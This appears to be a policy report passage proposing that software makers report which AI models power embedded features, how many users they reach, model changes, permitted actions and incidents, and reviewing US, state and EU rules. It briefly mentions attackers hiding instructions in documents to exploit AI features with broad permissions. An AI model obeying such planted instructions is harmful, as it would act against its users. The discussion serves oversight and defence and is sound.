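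Incident reporting has a similar gap. The governor's memo on signing New York's RAISE Act, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an incident involves a model that an unaffiliated company modified. That is fair to the developer, but the company that modified the model, which probably knows most about the incident, may have no duty to report it. Members of the public may also report incidents, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, but a customer who receives a strange refund letter has no obvious reason to suspect that a model was involved.

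An older California law comes closer to covering changes. According to Plural Policy, another bill tracker, it requires developers to post documentation on their training data whenever they release a generative AI service, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians. A software maker that retrained a model for spreadsheets might have to comply, but one that only switched model suppliers probably wouldn't. The required documentation also doesn't cover where the model runs.

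Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on their models what the models can do and where they fail. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents. The Act does not require software makers to send developers a list of features or users in return. Software makers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated text in a form that computers can read. But the marking rule exempts assistance with standard editing, which covers much of the AI in email programs and word processors.

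The Act is stricter about "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants. The maker of a human-resources program with such a feature will have to monitor the program after release and report serious incidents, even if the model belongs to someone else. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month.

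| Rule | Applies from | Must a firm that only adds another company's model report to a public authority? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Normally no |
| EU AI Act, transparency to users | Mostly August 2026 | No, but it must inform users |
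| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, including serious incidents |

### The American government's list of its own AI

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but for a long time they could leave out most embedded AI. *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) quotes earlier instructions to exclude "AI embedded within common commercial products". The instructions gave word processors and map navigation as examples but didn't define the exemption further.

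That exemption no longer applies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, says that agencies can't omit such uses entirely, though it calls a separate entry for each one impracticable. It lists 20 common uses, including sorting email, summarising meetings and "AI-assisted tools in word processors", which an agency can certify once, however many offices have them. Any other use needs its own entry, whether the AI is standalone or embedded, and so does any use that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are outside the inventory, and most basic research is exempt.

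Reports from two small agencies show what the new form collects. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), from the US International Trade Commission, lists eleven common uses, nine of them with Microsoft 365 Copilot. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from a commission that hears workplace-safety disputes, lists five. Every entry in both gives the number of licences or users as "1-100". OSHRC answered no for planning routes with AI-driven maps, although the form offers Google Maps and Apple Maps as examples. Presumably it meant that it hasn't adopted a map service for official work, not that its staff never use one.

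The form has a column for the product but none for the model, its version, the date it last changed or what it may do. An agency using Copilot in Excel could have given identical answers before and after Microsoft switched models in summer 2026. The longer form for individual entries has fields for the vendor and the start date, but it has no field for the model either.

Government Executive (2026) counted 102 inventoried uses that ran on some version of Copilot and 25 that ran on Claude. It also reported that the Trump administration had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. Microsoft offers Claude models inside some Copilot products. An official with only the inventory could find the 25 Claude entries but couldn't tell whether any of the 102 Copilot entries also depended on Claude.

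The totals are a poor measure of growth. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 uses. But NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 without any major change in its use of AI, because it began to include research projects. The number of agencies taking part also grew, from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. A single entry can be a pilot with five users or a chatbot available to more than 10,000 employees.

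Self-reporting has been unreliable too. In an earlier audit, GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that 15 agencies correct or complete their inventories. The agencies had written instructions and little commercial reason to hide anything, so a reporting scheme for companies would need some way to check the answers.

### Proposals for monitoring after release

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe what makes AI hard to monitor once people are using it. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US government's standards institute and draws on 87 papers and three workshops. They cover whether a system works, stays secure and is good for its users, and deliberately leave out adoption and diffusion.

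Many of the problems Rao and colleagues record come from not knowing where AI is being used. Workshop participants complained that they had no standard way to discover which websites use AI, or which models those sites run. They had trouble checking new AI features against policy as fast as vendors added them to existing products. Some didn't know which systems their own staff were using, especially on personal devices. Rao and colleagues collect these problems for others to solve and don't propose a duty to report.

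*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) recommends that governments seek three kinds of linked data: where companies integrate models, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm or other effects follow. Companies that host models would supply the first kind, including the volume of requests by industry and region. Application makers would supply the second, such as the purpose of requests and whether the AI can use tools like a web browser. Incident reports and social statistics would provide much of the third.

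Linking matters because a count of harms means little without a count of users. Suppose a regulator receives 12 reports in spring of assistants built on one model making wrong payments, and 30 in autumn. If those assistants reached 1 million people in spring and 3 million in autumn, the rate has fallen:

Spring: 12 / 1 million users = 12 per million

Autumn: 30 / 3 million users = 10 per million

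Without the user numbers, the regulator would see incidents more than double and might restrict a model whose safety had slightly improved.

Software makers should report how many people use the AI embedded in their products. Stein and colleagues would usually get the size of the user base from model hosts, but a host often can't tell how many people are behind a software company's requests. The software maker can count them, at least those with accounts.

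A more technical approach is to require a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, customers can check whether their software contains it. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already describe AI models. If every office program had come with such a list, a government could have found the products built on a particular Chinese open-weight model far more quickly than the House committees did in seven months of asking companies.

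But an ordinary ingredient list describes one release of a program, so a silent update would put it out of date. The maker would have to keep the list current on a page that dates each entry and preserves the old ones. The list should also name the original model when a company has adapted and renamed one, as Cursor's maker did with a model from Moonshot AI.

### A minimal report, step by step

A reporting scheme could leave out most of what researchers would like. The company that sells or gives away the host software would file the report, because it chooses the model and knows the users. It would report only on features that run for at least 1 million people a month in the country concerned. According to Stein and colleagues, the EU's Digital Services Act sets its threshold for very large platforms at 45 million users. That looks too high here, since Fortune estimates that at most 20 million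 people worldwide pay for Copilot features.

The maker would file every three months and report any change of model within two weeks. The table shows an invented entry for a spreadsheet assistant.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Another developer's model, version 4.1, for 80% of requests; the maker's own model, version 1.2, adapted from a named open-weight model, for 20% |
| People reached in a month | Available to 30 million; ran for 6 million |
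| Changes | 9 March: the maker's own model began to answer requests. 2 April: its share reached 20% |
| Permitted actions | May read and edit the open workbook. May not open other files, send messages or spend money |
| Incidents | One: the assistant replaced formulas with fixed numbers in about 400 workbooks; fixed on 15 April |

Governments could require software makers to report the **model and version** behind each feature. Evaluators test models by name, so this would link their results to the products people use. If a test found a serious weakness in version 4.1, a regulator could list the affected features the same day. Microsoft's audit log lets an employer identify affected features only for its own staff.

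Software makers could be required to report how many people have an AI feature and how many people it ran for at least once. "Ran" has to include automatic features, so that someone who receives autocomplete suggestions counts even if they never asked for one. Existing surveys and usage counts miss many of these people. Rewording a survey question, as the Census Bureau has done twice, also wouldn't interrupt a data series built on these reports.

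If regulators added up the reported numbers, they could count some people more than once. If one assistant runs for 6 million people and another for 4 million, the two reach anywhere from 6 to 10 million, depending on how many people use both. A short survey asking people which programs they use would narrow the range.

Governments could require software makers to report the **date of each change** to the AI model in a program. Economists could use these dates to look for effects. If half of a program's customers got a new model in March and the rest in June, researchers could compare how many orders the two groups handled in the months between. Outside testers could also time their checks to the changes. Makers would have to report partial changes, since a new model often starts with a small share of requests. The rule would need a cut-off, such as 5% of requests, but that might have missed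 the first weeks of Microsoft's switch in Excel.

Governments could require software makers to report **which actions each AI feature is permitted to take**. A fixed checklist would be enough. It would cover whether the feature can read other files, browse the web, run code, send messages or spend money, and whether a person must approve each action. Neither capability tests nor the usage records that developers publish provide this information. Regulators could use the answers to identify which products would let an attacker do the most damage by hiding instructions in a document.

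**Incidents.** Developers' misuse reports and national attack statistics seldom show which product was involved. The RAISE Act's form, as IRMI describes it, includes the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A software maker's version should add the feature, the model version and the actions the feature took. Ordinary wrong answers shouldn't count, because makers would have to file constantly. A sensible definition might cover actions the feature had no permission to take, leaks of customers' data, and errors that spread to hundreds of customers before anyone noticed. Makers would report the worst incidents within 72 hours and could include the rest in their quarterly filing.

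The United States looks unlikely to create a new federal reporting duty for now. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But the government also buys software, so OMB could add columns for model, version, last change and permitted actions to the form that agencies already fill in, and agencies could require vendors to supply the answers as a condition of sale. Britain may have an easier route. Stein and colleagues point out that its Digital Economy Act lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer surveys, so the office might be able to collect user counts without a new AI law.

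### Trade secrets and security

Software makers will object that their choice of model is a trade secret. The objection is weak for the model's name, because Microsoft already shows its business customers the model's name, version and provider in their audit logs, and has published an article about its own model in Excel. The objection is stronger for each supplier's share of requests, because rivals and suppliers could use that information to work out costs and bargaining positions. The regulator could publish the models' names and the dates they change, and keep shares and user counts confidential.

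Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality in other industries has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. The usual compromise is to publish totals for groups of companies, but that works badly in a market this concentrated. If the regulator publishes a total of 50 million users for office assistants and only two companies make them, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. In such markets, the government would have to either publish broad ranges, such as 10 to 50 million, or accept that competitors will learn something. The objection is valid to that extent, although it's hard to see how Microsoft would be harmed much if rivals knew roughly how many people use Copilot.

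The security objection is more serious. An attacker who had found a flaw in one model could use a public list of which products use which model, and what each is permitted to do, to pick the best targets. The list would help most with open-weight models, which the attacker could download and practise on in private. The regulator should therefore publish only a rough category of permitted actions, and withhold details of an incident until the maker has fixed the cause. Makers could also report the exact version of an open-weight model to the regulator alone.

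The regulator would still have the weaknesses of hundreds of products in one database, which attackers would want. It could reduce the risk by storing incident details separately from the list of features and deleting data it no longer needs, but some risk would remain. A government that can't protect such a database should collect only the public items.

### Privacy and the cost to small firms

Most of the scheme raises few privacy problems because it collects counts rather than conversations. Stein and colleagues also suggest collecting anonymised chat logs from users who consent, which would be valuable to researchers but belong in a separate project. Incident reports raise a harder privacy problem because, according to a warning cited by Rao and colleagues, the times and details of an AI agent's activity can help someone identify its user. A report could give the week of the incident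 instead of the minute and leave out the customer's name, and the regulator could ask for more detail only when it investigates.

Cost is mostly a question of where to set the threshold. Suppose a large maker has 40 features above 1 million users and spends two hours on each quarterly entry:

40 × 2 × 4 = 320 hours a year

That is about two months of one person's work, plus the work of setting up the counts. A company with a single popular feature would need about a day a year. A threshold based on users seems better than the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, which would exempt a small firm whose free writing assistant had 20 million users.

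Small makers may also not know when their supplier has changed the model. The scheme would have to require developers and cloud companies to tell them, adding to what the EU already requires developers to pass on. New York will charge large frontier developers a fee to cover administering their disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A similar fee on the biggest software makers could pay for the registry.

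A user threshold leaves out specialised software. A program that 3,000 pharmacies use to check prescriptions would never reach 1 million users, though a bad update to it could hurt people. Lowering the threshold for everyone would bring in thousands of trivial features. A second, much lower threshold for features that take actions in medicine, banking or public utilities would be better, but someone would have to decide which features those are, and small firms in those industries would have a fair complaint about the paperwork.

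### Could companies game the reports?

Software makers could avoid a reporting threshold based on user numbers, most easily by presenting one assistant as ten features with 900,000 users each, just under the threshold. The rule should therefore add together the users of all features that are in the same host program and use the same model. A maker could also count only people who clicked something, so the regulator must define who counts as a user.

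If model hosts also reported the volume of requests from each big software company, the regulator could catch larger errors by comparing the two filings. If a maker reported that its assistant ran for 50,000 people while its host recorded 400 million requests a month, that would be 8,000 requests per person, and the regulator could ask the maker to explain. The two numbers would never match exactly, but a gap that large would be easy to see. The regulator could also check a sample of companies more closely, using Illinois's audits as a model.

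This comparison isn't possible when a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, because there is no separate host to ask. The regulator would then depend on audits and on employees willing to report a false filing. Stein and colleagues expect data collection to be difficult when many small hosts run open-weight models.

Incident reports are the hardest item to keep reliable. Stein and colleagues note that having to report misuse can give companies a reason to detect less of it, and the same applies to any failure that makes a product look bad. A company with a good monitoring team could report 50 incidents while a careless rival reported none. Governments could reduce this problem by penalising companies only for hiding incidents they knew about, and by letting customers and security researchers file reports directly. Neither measure would reveal a failure that nobody had looked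 for, so a low count should not be treated as evidence that a company's features are safe.
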